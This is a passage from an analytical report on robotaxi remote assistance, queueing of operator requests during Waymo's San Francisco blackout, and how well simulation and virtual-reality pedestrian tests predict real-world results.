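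Zoox does have federal duties concerning its remote operators, because it runs its robotaxis under an NHTSA exemption that expressly permits remote assistance and requires training and reporting. NHTSA could attach similar conditions to other companies' exemptions, requiring them to report wrong answers from remote operators. Waymo's car in Austin was a modified Jaguar with ordinary controls, so a rule that covered it would probably have to apply to driverless vehicles in general.

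## The San Francisco power outage: too many requests at once

Three weeks before the agent in Austin gave a Waymo car the wrong answer, a power outage in San Francisco delayed agents' answers to other Waymo cars. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation of Pacific Gas and Electric, the local power company, cut electricity to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars sent so many requests that the agents fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

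Much of the evidence comes from Waymo. It shows what happens when the fleet's agents are slow to answer, but not how well the cars or the agents judge pedestrians.

### From the first dark signal to the suspension

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they should go, a precaution from the company's early deployment. The check makes sense for a single car, because the ADS could drive into crossing traffic if it mistook a working red light for a dead one, and an agent usually answers promptly.

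Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but by Waymo's account its cars had no notable trouble with them for hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling cars back because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume, and cars had to wait longer for answers. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed them the next day, except where the power was still out.

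According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told city supervisors that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Both accounts may be true, since a few badly placed cars could keep her dispatchers busy without standing out in fleet-wide figures. Waymo does not explain why requests jumped at 5 p.m. Darkness may have contributed, though this is a guess based on the sun setting at about that time.

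Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. (SFCTA also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it mistakes stops for cars.) At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

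The 96% figure is only partly reassuring, because it counts a car as a success even if it blocks a junction for fifty minutes before driving off. The commission asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo did not say. Waymo fairly points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the stops would have affected at most about 23% of those crossings.

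The stalled cars also caused a queue on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Carroll said that her dispatchers called it 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

### A queue with 70 agents and 3,000 cars

A rough model can use the February 2026 figures from McNamara's letter to Senator Markey: about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 cars. The fleet was somewhat smaller during the outage, at more than 2,500 cars according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The handling time and request rates below are assumptions.

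If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars asks once every 30 minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute, and the agents are busy 71% of the time.

This looks comfortable as long as the cars ask for unrelated reasons. One car meets a badly parked van in Phoenix while another meets a hesitant pedestrian in Los Angeles, and the random ups and downs mostly cancel out. If requests are independent and average 100 a minute, more than 140 would arrive in one minute only about once every eleven days, and the agents would soon catch up. McNamara writes that Waymo plans its staffing by tracking requests by city and time of day, which works well for unrelated requests.

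A blackout gives many cars the same reason to ask for help at once. If each car asks once every 10 minutes, the agents receive 300 requests a minute but can answer only 140, so the backlog grows by 160 a minute. After 10 minutes, 1,600 requests are waiting, and the last one will wait over 11 more minutes (1,600/140) for an answer.

The simple sum can't continue for long. After 55 minutes, the time between the jump in requests and Waymo's suspension of rides, it would give a backlog of 8,800 requests from 3,000 cars. A car that is waiting for an answer doesn't ask again, so the arrivals slow down as more cars get stuck. If *Q* cars are waiting and the rest each ask after driving for 10 minutes, the backlog changes each minute by

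$$\frac{3000-Q}{10} - 140$$

This reaches zero at *Q* = 1,600. With the correction, about 1,000 cars are waiting after 10 minutes instead of 1,600, but the backlog still climbs towards 1,600 and stays there. The agents are working at full capacity, and more than half the fleet is stopped.

| Each car asks after driving for | Requests per minute at first | Cars waiting once the backlog settles | Time from request to answer |
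|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100 | about 50 | 0.5 min |
| 20 minutes | 150 | 200 | 1.4 min |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 1,600 | 11.4 min |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 2,300 | 16.4 min |

If each car asks for help every 10 minutes instead of every 20, the wait becomes eight times as long. Even after every signal came back on, the agents would need about 25 minutes to clear a backlog of 1,600 waiting cars if the cars went back to asking every 30 minutes.

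The real outage produced far fewer requests than this. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, requests would have averaged about 20 a minute between noon and 5:55 p.m. To overwhelm 70 agents, they must have bunched together, taken much longer than 30 seconds each, or arrived when the agents were already busy. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which could have slowed the exchanges. In the model, if each request took 45 seconds, the agents could handle only 93 a minute and would fall behind even on an ordinary day.

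### What the ratio of cars to agents leaves out

At a hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo declined to tell the supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars, SFCTA reports. The figures in McNamara's letter had already put it at about 43 cars for each agent. Whether that is too many depends on how often the cars ask and how long the answers take. With *N* cars, *c* agents, a handling time *h* and an average interval *τ* between one car's requests, the agents keep up only if

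$$\frac{N}{c} < \frac{\tau}{h}$$

If each answer takes 30 seconds, one agent can handle 43 cars as long as each car asks no more than about once every 21 minutes. The limit is 60 cars per agent if each car asks every 30 minutes, and 20 if each asks every 10 minutes.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,488 cars in November 2026. With 70 agents, that would be 64 cars each, too many for one agent even if each car asked for help only once every 30 minutes. Waymo may have hired more agents since February, and McNamara says that its cars ask less often per mile as the software improves. But a lower average helps little in a blackout, when the agents' workload depends on how often the cars ask about dark signals.

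The cars' rule for requesting help doesn't account for the queue. Each request delays the ones behind it, so the wait grows with the number of other cars asking. A rule that treats the wait as fixed, which is reasonable for a single car, will send a car into a queue of 1,600 even when it would do better to decide alone.

The queue normally stays short partly because the ADS resolves most of its questions before an agent answers. But during the outage the traffic lights stayed dark, and Waymo's cars were waiting for an agent to confirm that they were out.

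### Crowds leaving a stadium or a school

The Drive quotes a passenger who gave up on his Waymo during the blackout and walked. He thought all the people crossing without working traffic lights had confused the car. He could not know what the software was doing, but the dead signals made pedestrians harder to predict for every car in the area at once.

The same thing happens without a blackout whenever a match or a school day ends. If 100 cars near a stadium each ask about a pedestrian once a minute, they send as many requests as the whole fleet does on an ordinary evening. In the model, about 41 such cars use up all the agents' spare time. Because all the cars share one pool of agents, a crowd in one city could delay answers to cars in another.

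Many schools finish at about the same time. If a car outside each of 300 schools asked for help once a minute for 15 minutes, the requests would overload the agents even if no two cars were on the same street.

Waiting helps less in a crowd. When one woman crosses or walks off, someone else takes her place at the kerb, and an answer about her doesn't help the car with the next person. It is more useful for one remote operator to tell every car nearby that the match has ended and people will be in the road for the next half-hour. The cars could then slow down, take another street or pick up their passengers a few blocks away.

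Waymo has reason to prepare for many requests at once, because in August 2026 it announced a partnership with the Las Vegas Raiders football team and the team's stadium to carry fans to and from games (Waymo, 2026).

### What each remedy costs

Hiring more agents would help only up to a point. Keeping up with 300 requests a minute would take 150 agents, 80 more than Waymo has on duty, and on an ordinary evening they would be busy only a third of the time. At a hypothetical $30 an hour, keeping 80 more agents on duty around the clock would cost $21 million a year, or about $1 per trip at 400,000 trips a week. That isn't prohibitive, but if each car asked for help every five minutes, Waymo would need 300 agents.

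Staff on call are cheaper, but they have to start work within minutes, because in the model a third of the fleet is waiting after ten minutes. An automatic alert would help, and Waymo told the commission it now has one for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. Waymo also says it has strengthened its "surge-staffing", without giving numbers, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026).

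Agents can also answer the riskiest requests first. SFCTA reports that Waymo has created a kind of triage for operational problems. If a tenth of the 300 requests come from cars blocking a junction or an ambulance, the agents can answer those 30 almost at once. But triage adds no capacity, so the other 270 still have to wait for a free agent, and a car that was harmless when it stopped may be blocking a fire engine twenty minutes later. The ranking also depends on what the car detects, so an ADS that hasn't detected the ambulance behind it will send a routine request.

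When many cars need the same answer, sharing one is far more efficient than answering each car separately. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there further evidence that a signal that looks dead really is. But one mistake can then affect the whole fleet. If agents are wrong 2% of the time, 7,000 separate answers contain about 140 scattered errors, while a single shared answer has a 2% chance of being wrong at all 7,000 crossings. The average number of errors is the same, but the worst case is much worse. A company can reduce this risk by having five people check the answer, which is practical when there is only one question. Power also returns street by street, so a car should still obey any working signal it detects in the marked area.

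Waymo can also have its cars ask for help less often. In the model, it would have to eliminate more than half of the 300 requests, and the agents would miss any mistakes they would have caught by answering them. After the outage, Waymo said it was refining its confirmation rules so that the cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively".

A police officer may be directing traffic at a dark junction, as many were that evening, and a car that goes when its turn comes could drive on despite the officer's raised hand. Rivers reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all its cars, partly because some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall shows that the cars were still making mistakes at the sort of junction where an extra check is useful, though nothing suggests that the changes after the blackout caused those mistakes.

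A better onboard default limits the harm from a slow answer. McNamara writes that a car which loses its connection to the agents can drive on and find a place to pull over. In the blackout, cars that were connected but got no answer stayed at the junction, which was worse for everyone behind them. A time limit would remove this inconsistency. After, say, 60 seconds without a reply, the car would act as if the connection had failed. It would need a place to pull over, and because it would be moving without confirmation, it should first check that the way to the kerb is clear of people.

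On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, according to Entrepreneur. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, while others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. Waymo later said that some cars had run out of battery while stuck in the traffic.

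SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos waiting behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Human drivers took a while to realise that none of them was going to move. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and did not mention a backlog of requests, so the incident is weak evidence about its staffing. It more clearly shows the problem with waiting behind a stopped car by default, which is normally polite but blocks the road when the whole fleet does it. Telling the cars behind that the first one was disabled would have been another good use of a shared answer.

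Waymo can also take cars off the road before trouble starts. On November 18, 2026, it tracked an approaching storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least two cars were still stranded, one of them blocking a flooded junction. Reducing the fleet leaves fewer cars to get stuck, but passengers lose rides when bad weather makes them want one. It also requires advance warning, which is available for storms and football matches but not for substation fires.

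It doesn't exist for earthquakes either, which could take out the traffic signals and the phone network together. Extra agents, triage and shared answers all depend on that network, so the cars would have only their own software. Koopman told Cyprus Mail that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake properly. A convincing test would be to cut the connection to a few hundred cars at once and record where they stop.

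## Do failures found in simulation recur on a test track?

Engineers do much of this testing in simulators because cutting the connection to hundreds of robotaxis would be expensive, and nobody should stage near-collisions with people on a public street. A simulated car can encounter a thousand pedestrians overnight without endangering anyone. The results are useful only if the real car would fail in the same situations.

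In 2020, Fremont and colleagues repeated on a California test track some of the pedestrian crossings that an automated car had failed or passed in simulation. The car behaved unsafely in 62.5% of the runs that repeated a simulated failure, and safely in 93.3% of those that repeated a simulated success. The car had no remote operator to ask, so these results are evidence about the vehicle only.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), which maps 235 peer-reviewed studies, describes two ways a simulator can mislead. If it is easier than the real world, it can miss a fault and create false confidence. It can also raise false alarms by producing failures that the real car doesn't have. Each of the two percentages from 2020 measures one of these problems.

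### From a script to a dummy on the track

Fremont and colleagues wrote their scenarios in Scenic, a programming language in which a value can be a range or a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. Their script described a pedestrian who starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then continues. It left open when she starts, how far she walks before stopping and how long she hesitates. Each set of values makes one test case.

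The VerifAI toolkit sampled the values and ran the cases in a simulator with a copy of the track, GoMentum Station in Concord. VerifAI can sample the ranges evenly or concentrate on regions where the car has already done badly.

The team also wrote its safety requirement in a formal language, so that software could score each run instead of merely passing or failing it. For a rule that the car must always stay at least *d*ₛ metres from the pedestrian, the score is

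$$\rho = \min_t\,[d(t) - d_s]$$

where *d*(*t*) is the distance between them at time *t*. With an invented limit of 2 metres, a car that never comes closer than 5 metres scores 3. One that passes at 2.1 metres scores 0.1, and one that passes at 1 metre scores −1. A negative score is a failure even if the car touches nobody, and a small positive score is a near miss that a simple pass mark would hide.

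Track time is scarce, so the team repeated only a few of the simulated cases. They chose some failures, some clear successes and some cases near the boundary between the two. Repeating only the failures would have revealed any that occur only in simulation, but not cases that succeed in simulation and fail on the track.

On the track, Apollo, an open-source automated driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, drove a Lincoln MKZ. A moving platform carried a dummy through the pedestrian's programmed movements.

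Researchers still use Scenic to generate scenarios. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) reconstructs recorded crashes and samples 2,000 variants of each for the CARLA simulator. It compares the simulated scenes with police sketches. This comparison can confirm the layout of a crash, but not that a real car would respond like the simulated one.

### Twenty-three runs

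The percentages from 2020 rest on very few runs:

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

Five failures in eight runs are compatible with a true recurrence rate of about 24% to 91%. For the successes, the range is about 68% to nearly 100%. Both ranges should be wider, because they were calculated as if the runs were independent, and some runs repeated the same test case.

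The simulator still helped predict where the car would behave unsafely on the track. The car was about nine times as likely to do so in a case it had failed in simulation as in one it had passed. If the simulation and track results were unrelated, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. A team with one day at a track should therefore spend much of it on cases the car failed in simulation.

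The experiment tested one car with an early version of Apollo in a single family of crossings. Its percentages don't show how well today's simulators predict the behaviour of today's robotaxis.

### Why the car behaves differently on the track

Differences in sensing, timing and vehicle dynamics can each change the outcome. Real laser scanners and cameras produce noisier data than simulated ones. If a dummy sets off a quarter of a second late, a car at 20 km/h is 1.4 metres closer when it enters the road, which is enough to turn a near miss into a failure. Real brakes and tyres may also respond differently from simulated ones.

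Four disagreements are too few to show which cause matters most. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) separated the causes in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a small model car on indoor tracks. The car had to keep to its lane and avoid stationary obstacles. Its software came in two versions, a modular one with separate perception, planning and control, and an end-to-end one in which a neural network turned camera images directly into driving commands.

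The researchers tested each version in full simulation and in the real room. They also tried two mixtures: a real car driving on simulated sensor data, and "mixed reality", in which software inserts virtual objects into real sensor data. On an easy course, every run succeeded. The other tests produced these failures:

| | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Real world |
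|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

None of the five failures found in simulation recurred in the real world. In tests that the simulated car had always passed, the real car failed seven of 24 runs, counting those on the easy course.

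When the researchers then gave the modular planner the true positions of the obstacles, all eight real runs on the hard course succeeded, so perception had caused the earlier failures. The simulated car also braked in about 12% less distance than the real one and turned left much more tightly, but these differences did not cause failures on that course. Because the experiment used a model car avoiding stationary objects, it is weak evidence about how often a robotaxi's simulated failures recur, but better evidence that tests with simulated sensors can miss important faults.

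Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, similarly said that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

### Agreement on what?

A simulation can match reality in whether the car fails, the path it takes, or which of two systems is better. Suppose system A fails 10% of its simulated tests and 20% of its track tests, while system B fails 5% and 12%. The simulation ranks the systems correctly but underestimates both failure rates. The ranking may be enough to choose between two versions of the software, but not to decide whether either is safe enough to carry passengers.

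*Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) measures agreement on rankings across six combinations of planning and control software. It also cites a review of 38 small-vehicle studies, which found that researchers rarely examined differences between simulation and hardware in depth.

*VP-AutoTest* (2025) reports a strong correlation between real-world runs and tests that combined virtual and physical elements, although the combined tests showed larger oscillations. Even when the car's paths correlate closely over a whole drive, an oscillation may determine whether it stops short of a pedestrian.

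### Pedestrian tests in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the 2020 experiment is *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Michigan's Mcity test facility. The researchers tested Autoware, the open-source ADS used in Nagoya, in a simulated copy of the facility. They sorted cases by how hard the car would have to brake, left out the trivial and impossible ones, and ran each remaining case three times.

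Autoware hit nobody in the 50 cases where pedestrians used a crosswalk, but 79% of the 33 cases where they crossed elsewhere ended in a collision. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), attributes such collisions to a failure to recognise that pedestrians away from crosswalks intend to cross, a weakness that Uber's software also had in Tempe. In one case the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 7 metres to stop from 20 mph and 15 metres from 30 mph, the speed limit on the simulated roads.

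Liu and colleagues did not repeat those 33 cases on the track with Autoware. Their physical pedestrian tests used a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software. A low robotic platform carried a child dummy into the road, using satellite positioning to start when the car reached the right distance and speed. The Tesla received no information from the platform. It drove at 20 mph and passed all five cases, but five passes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%.

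At Mcity, Autoware drove a real Lincoln MKZ among virtual vehicles, whose exact positions were sent straight to its planner. Liu and colleagues report various crashes consistent with those in simulation but give no count. Because the test bypassed perception, it could not expose the kind of fault hidden by the model car's simulator. The study therefore provides no pedestrian figure comparable with the 62.5% from 2020.

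Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European buyers, now has a more systematic check. Under its *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), which applies from January 2026, manufacturers can submit simulated results, including pedestrian crossings at 10 to 60 km/h. Euro NCAP then picks cases at random and repeats them physically. At least 75% of the repeats in each group of scenarios must match the simulation.

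For crossings, Euro NCAP allows the simulation and the track test to differ by up to 0.25 seconds in the time to collision at which automatic braking starts, and by up to 1 m/s in impact speed. Both tolerances are provisional. At 40 km/h, a car covers 2.8 metres in 0.25 seconds. A simulated car that just avoids the dummy could count as a match for a real one that hits it at 3 km/h.

Random selection is an improvement because a manufacturer can't prepare only the cases it expects Euro NCAP to repeat. But the protocol allows simulations to assume perfect perception within the sensors' field of view. It also sets rules for comparing simulation and track results, but doesn't report how often simulated failures recurred on the track. It covers crash avoidance in ordinary new cars, not how driverless cars make decisions.

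In Liu and colleagues' simulation, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. This supports their model of ordinary traffic, but it doesn't test how a driverless car behaves near a hesitant pedestrian.

### From confirmed failures to a failure rate

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of all the crossings a script can generate fail in simulation. If the 2020 percentages applied to all of them, the share that fails on the track would be

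$$0.02 \times 0.625 + 0.98 \times 0.067 \approx 0.078$$

About five in six of these failures would come from cases that the car had passed in simulation. Although 93.3% is a high rate, the remaining 6.7% applies to a far larger number of cases. A company that repeated only its simulated failures would therefore miss most of these failures.

Even 7.8% would be a rate per generated test case, not per mile or per pedestrian. For a road rate, each situation has to count according to how often it occurs:

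$$\text{failures per mile} = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here *wᵢ* is the number of times per mile that the car meets situation *i*, and *fᵢ* is the chance that it fails there. Autoware collided in 79% of the selected cases away from crosswalks. With that same test result, a car would hit someone about every 12,700 miles if it met such a case once every 10,000 miles, but about every 127 miles if it met one every 100 miles.

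Mcity's second test takes these frequencies into account. Its simulator makes dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles more common, then reduces the weight of each resulting crash to match. If a manoeuvre occurs 1,000 times as often as in normal traffic, a crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. By this method, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The reported crash types all involve other vehicles, so this figure doesn't give a crash rate for pedestrians either.

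Simulation results also depend on how the pedestrian is modelled. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) trained virtual pedestrians with human-like limits on perception and movement. These pedestrians had fewer collisions than the CARLA simulator's default walkers under the same conditions. A company could therefore improve its simulated safety record by changing only the pedestrian model. Separate experiments are needed to test how well people's behaviour in a simulator matches their behaviour on the street.

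### Testing the request as well as the car

No published study appears to have tested a request policy on simulated pedestrians, repeated the same cases on a track, and had remote operators answer in both. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies, of which 12 concern the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users and three concern communication networks. Their list of research targets has no category for request policies or remote operators. Their search ended in May 2026 and used terms such as "simulation" and "reality gap", so it could have missed a study described in other words.

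Existing studies cover only parts of the problem. Jiang and colleagues tested their request policy in simulation and then on a robot outdoors, but without cars or pedestrians. The Delft team tested its car and its remote drivers separately. *Introducing ROADS* was conducted entirely in a simulator, where participants had 120 seconds to resolve their requests.

*Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) offers a useful template, though its request goes to a driver in the car. Its ten questions include whether the car warned the driver, whether it then asked her to take over, and whether she did so in time. In the example, the car warns her at 6.04 seconds and asks her to take over at 7.96, leaving her 1.77 seconds to do so. The paper applies these checks only in simulation.

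A test for remote help would start by running every case with requests switched off, to establish what the car does alone. A request is needed if the car alone would come too close to the pedestrian, or would wait longer than an answer takes. The team would then switch requests on and record the same four things in both settings:

| | What counts | Why the track may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Needless request | The car asks, although alone it would have acted safely and as quickly | Noisier sensor data lower the ADS's confidence |
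| Missed request | The car doesn't ask, although it needed help | Unfamiliar sensor data make the ADS confident but wrong |
| Answer time | Every reply, including those that come too late to use | The network and the video are less reliable |
| Operator error | The answer contradicts the pedestrian's script | Real video shows different cues from computer graphics |

Perfect perception, which Euro NCAP allows and the Autoware track test used, would spoil this experiment. A request policy reacts to the ADS's uncertainty, and the ADS is much less uncertain when it receives the exact position and class of every object. If the car had perfect perception only in simulation, it might ask for help on the track in cases where it never asked before, or miss a pedestrian it had always detected. The simulation therefore needs realistic sensor errors, and the track car has to use its own sensors.

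An operator's failure to predict a dummy's movement is weak evidence of how well she would judge a person, because a dummy doesn't glance at the car or shift its weight before stepping out. The track runs can still use dummies to test the car's requests and how quickly operators answer. To measure operator errors, the team could film actors at the kerb beside a stationary car and test operators on the recordings. No operator should judge the same case in both settings, because she might remember the outcome.

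Track conditions will also vary, because environmental conditions on a proving ground cannot be replicated (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025). Alternating same-day runs with help requests enabled and disabled would keep a change in the light from being mistaken for an effect of the policy.

For each case, the team should check whether the simulation matches the test track on the request, the answer and the timing together, as well as on each separately. If each matches in 90% of cases and the mismatches are independent, all three match in only 73%. The simulator could therefore predict the wrong outcome more than a quarter of the time despite scoring well on each measure.

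Measuring operator errors requires the largest sample. To distinguish reliably between a 2% miss rate in simulation and a 4% rate on real video, the team would need about 1,100 answers in each setting about pedestrians who cross. That is far too many for live track runs, but 12 operators who each watched the same 100 recordings of crossing pedestrians would provide 1,200. Those answers would not be fully independent, because all 12 operators could misjudge the same recording, so the recordings should show as many different people as the budget allows.

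## The same crosswalk in virtual reality and on the road

Researchers at the University of Alcalá in Spain tested whether people treat a simulated car as they treat a real one by placing pedestrians in front of an automated car at a campus crosswalk and at a virtual copy of the crosswalk. A dummy on a track can't show this because it makes its programmed movements whatever the car does. When the car gave no signal, people let the virtual car come closer than the real one before they decided to cross. When a light on the bumper turned green for them, the difference was no longer clear.

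These results are evidence only about pedestrians, because the car followed a fixed braking plan and no remote operator took part. All the participants meant to cross, so the experiments measured when people would cross, not whether they would.

### The real crosswalk

*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2023) reports the road experiment, which had 18 male and 14 female participants with an average age of about 40. A computer-controlled production car drove towards them at 30 km/h on a one-lane road. It began braking either 40 metres before its stopping point, at 0.86 m/s², which takes about 9.6 seconds, or 20 metres before it, at 1.73 m/s², which takes about 4.8 seconds. The researchers call the late braking "aggressive", but it is less than a third of the 6 m/s² a car can reach on a dry road.

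A strip of lights on the front bumper was off in half of these runs. In the others it showed red while the car cruised and green once the car responded to the pedestrian. Participants knew what the colours meant, but not that the car would always stop. To make a collision seem possible, the researchers began with a run in which the car didn't stop and the participant only watched. The four combinations of braking and light followed in random order.

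Each participant stood with their back to the road until a staff member told them to turn round and walk to the crosswalk. A backup driver sat behind the wheel, hidden by the sun visor, and a supervisor in the back seat monitored the system and could trigger an emergency stop. Participants knew that the driver would step in only to prevent imminent harm, so they may have felt safer than they would in front of an unfamiliar car with an empty driver's seat.

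When the car braked early, people stepped into the lane while it was significantly further away than when it braked late. The light increased that distance further with early braking, but not significantly with late braking. On a seven-point scale, the light raised people's average confidence that the car would stop from 5.3 to 6.2 with early braking and from 4.7 to 5.3 with late braking (averages calculated from the published answer counts). With late braking, people reported more confidence but didn't step out significantly sooner, so a company that tested the light only with questionnaires would overestimate its effect.

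### Building the virtual copy

Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues compared the two settings in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024). Their 18 participants were aged 24 to 62, and a third were women. The paper doesn't report which setting participants experienced first, which matters because anyone who had already encountered the car on the road would have learned that it stops.

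The team built the virtual scene from OpenStreetMap and ran it in the CARLA simulator, with a virtual car of the same model and colour as the real one. They kept the road's dimensions, as well as the parked cars and plants that hid the traffic until a pedestrian had taken two or three steps. Participants wore a Meta Quest 2 headset and body sensors that made a virtual body move with their own. They walked in a clear space of 8 by 3 metres, where each real step matched one virtual step.

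The researchers identified the moment of decision from the pedestrian's movement, such as taking a first visible step after standing still or speeding up again after slowing down. They then measured how far away the car was at that moment and how long ago the pedestrian had first seen it.

### Later decisions, but not clearly longer ones

The table shows how strongly the data support each difference between the settings. The paper calls these figures "certainty" and calculates them as 100% minus the one-sided p-value, so 95.9% means p = 0.041, not a 95.9% chance that the difference is real.

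| In virtual reality, people... | Early braking, no light | Late braking, no light | Early braking, light | Late braking, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decided when the car was closer | 99.8% | 99.3% | 88.0% | 77.6% |
| took longer to decide after seeing the car | 95.9% | 88.4% | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| looked at the car for longer while crossing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| felt less safe | 99.4% | 92.2% | 55.6% | 28.1% |

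The distance result is convincing when the light is off, but the evidence for longer hesitation is much weaker. Only one of the four conditions is significant at the 5% level, and it would not be in a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction (p = 0.08).

The two measures can disagree because they start at different moments. If someone in a headset takes longer to turn round, walk forward and notice the car, the car will be closer when she decides, even if she then decides just as quickly. So part of the delay may come before the hesitation starts.

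Martín Serrano and colleagues combine four measures (distance, decision time, feeling of safety and how aggressive the braking seemed) using Fisher's method, which adds up the evidence from separate tests:

$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{4} \ln p_i$$

A larger *X* means stronger evidence. With the light off, the combined certainty that people were more cautious in virtual reality is 99.9% for early braking and 99.7% for late braking. With the light on, it falls to 72.5% and 26.4%. Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, but the car is usually closer by the time a slower person decides. The method therefore counts some of the same evidence twice, which makes the two high figures too high. The distance result doesn't depend on this method.

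People also tended to walk more slowly in the headset. When the car braked early with the light on, they took 2.5 strides in the four seconds around the decision, compared with 3.3 on the road. When it braked late with no light, they took 2.3 in both settings, so the paper's statement that people walked more slowly in the headset in every condition doesn't hold on this measure.

### Which effects carried over

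A simulator can get the timing wrong and still show correctly which design makes people cross sooner. Some of the Alcalá comparisons passed this easier test:

| Comparison | On the road | In virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| Early or late braking: when was the car further away at the decision? | Early | Early |
| Early braking: did the light increase the distance? | Yes | Yes |
| Late braking: did the light increase the distance? | No clear effect | Yes |
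| Early braking without the light or late braking with it: which gave the larger distance? | Early braking | No clear difference |
| Did the light make people feel safer? | Yes | Yes |
| Light off: did early braking make people feel safer? | Yes | No clear effect |

Braking early while showing a light worked in both settings. But people relied more on how the car moved when they were on the road, and the light influenced them more in virtual reality. A company that tested only in virtual reality might conclude that a light can make up for late braking, which the road results don't support.

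An effect that is significant in one setting but not the other may still be about the same size in both, and the paper doesn't directly test whether the sizes differ. The larger road study also found no clear benefit from the light when the car braked late, which makes the difference between settings more believable, although some people may have taken part in both studies.

Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2023), in *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions*, analysed the virtual crossings separately, including the time to collision when people entered the lane. With the light off, that time was longer for late braking than for early braking, whereas on the road it was shorter. This is probably because many people in the headset waited until the late-braking car had almost stopped, and time to collision becomes very large as a car comes to rest. A long time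 to collision can therefore mean either that the pedestrian was confident enough to go early or that she was too worried to go until the car had nearly stopped.

### Why a headset changes the decision

The Alcalá participants took fewer risks in virtual reality than on the road, even though nothing could hit them, so a lack of danger can't explain the main result. It may matter more when participants don't walk at all. *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* (2023) found that people who didn't physically cross accepted significantly shorter gaps and reported less stress. Participants who press a button to "cross" could therefore be bolder than they would be on a real road, whereas those who walk in virtual reality are more cautious.

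Poor perception of speed and distance fits the Alcalá results better. *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, a study of people who have lost half their field of vision, lists both problems among the limits of its virtual street. The Alcalá scene ran at only 15 to 20 frames a second, so a car at 30 km/h jumped 42 to 56 centimetres between frames. Early braking slows the car by only about a tenth in the first second, which would be hard to see at that frame rate. A bright green light is easy to see, and Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest dimming the virtual one to match the real strip.

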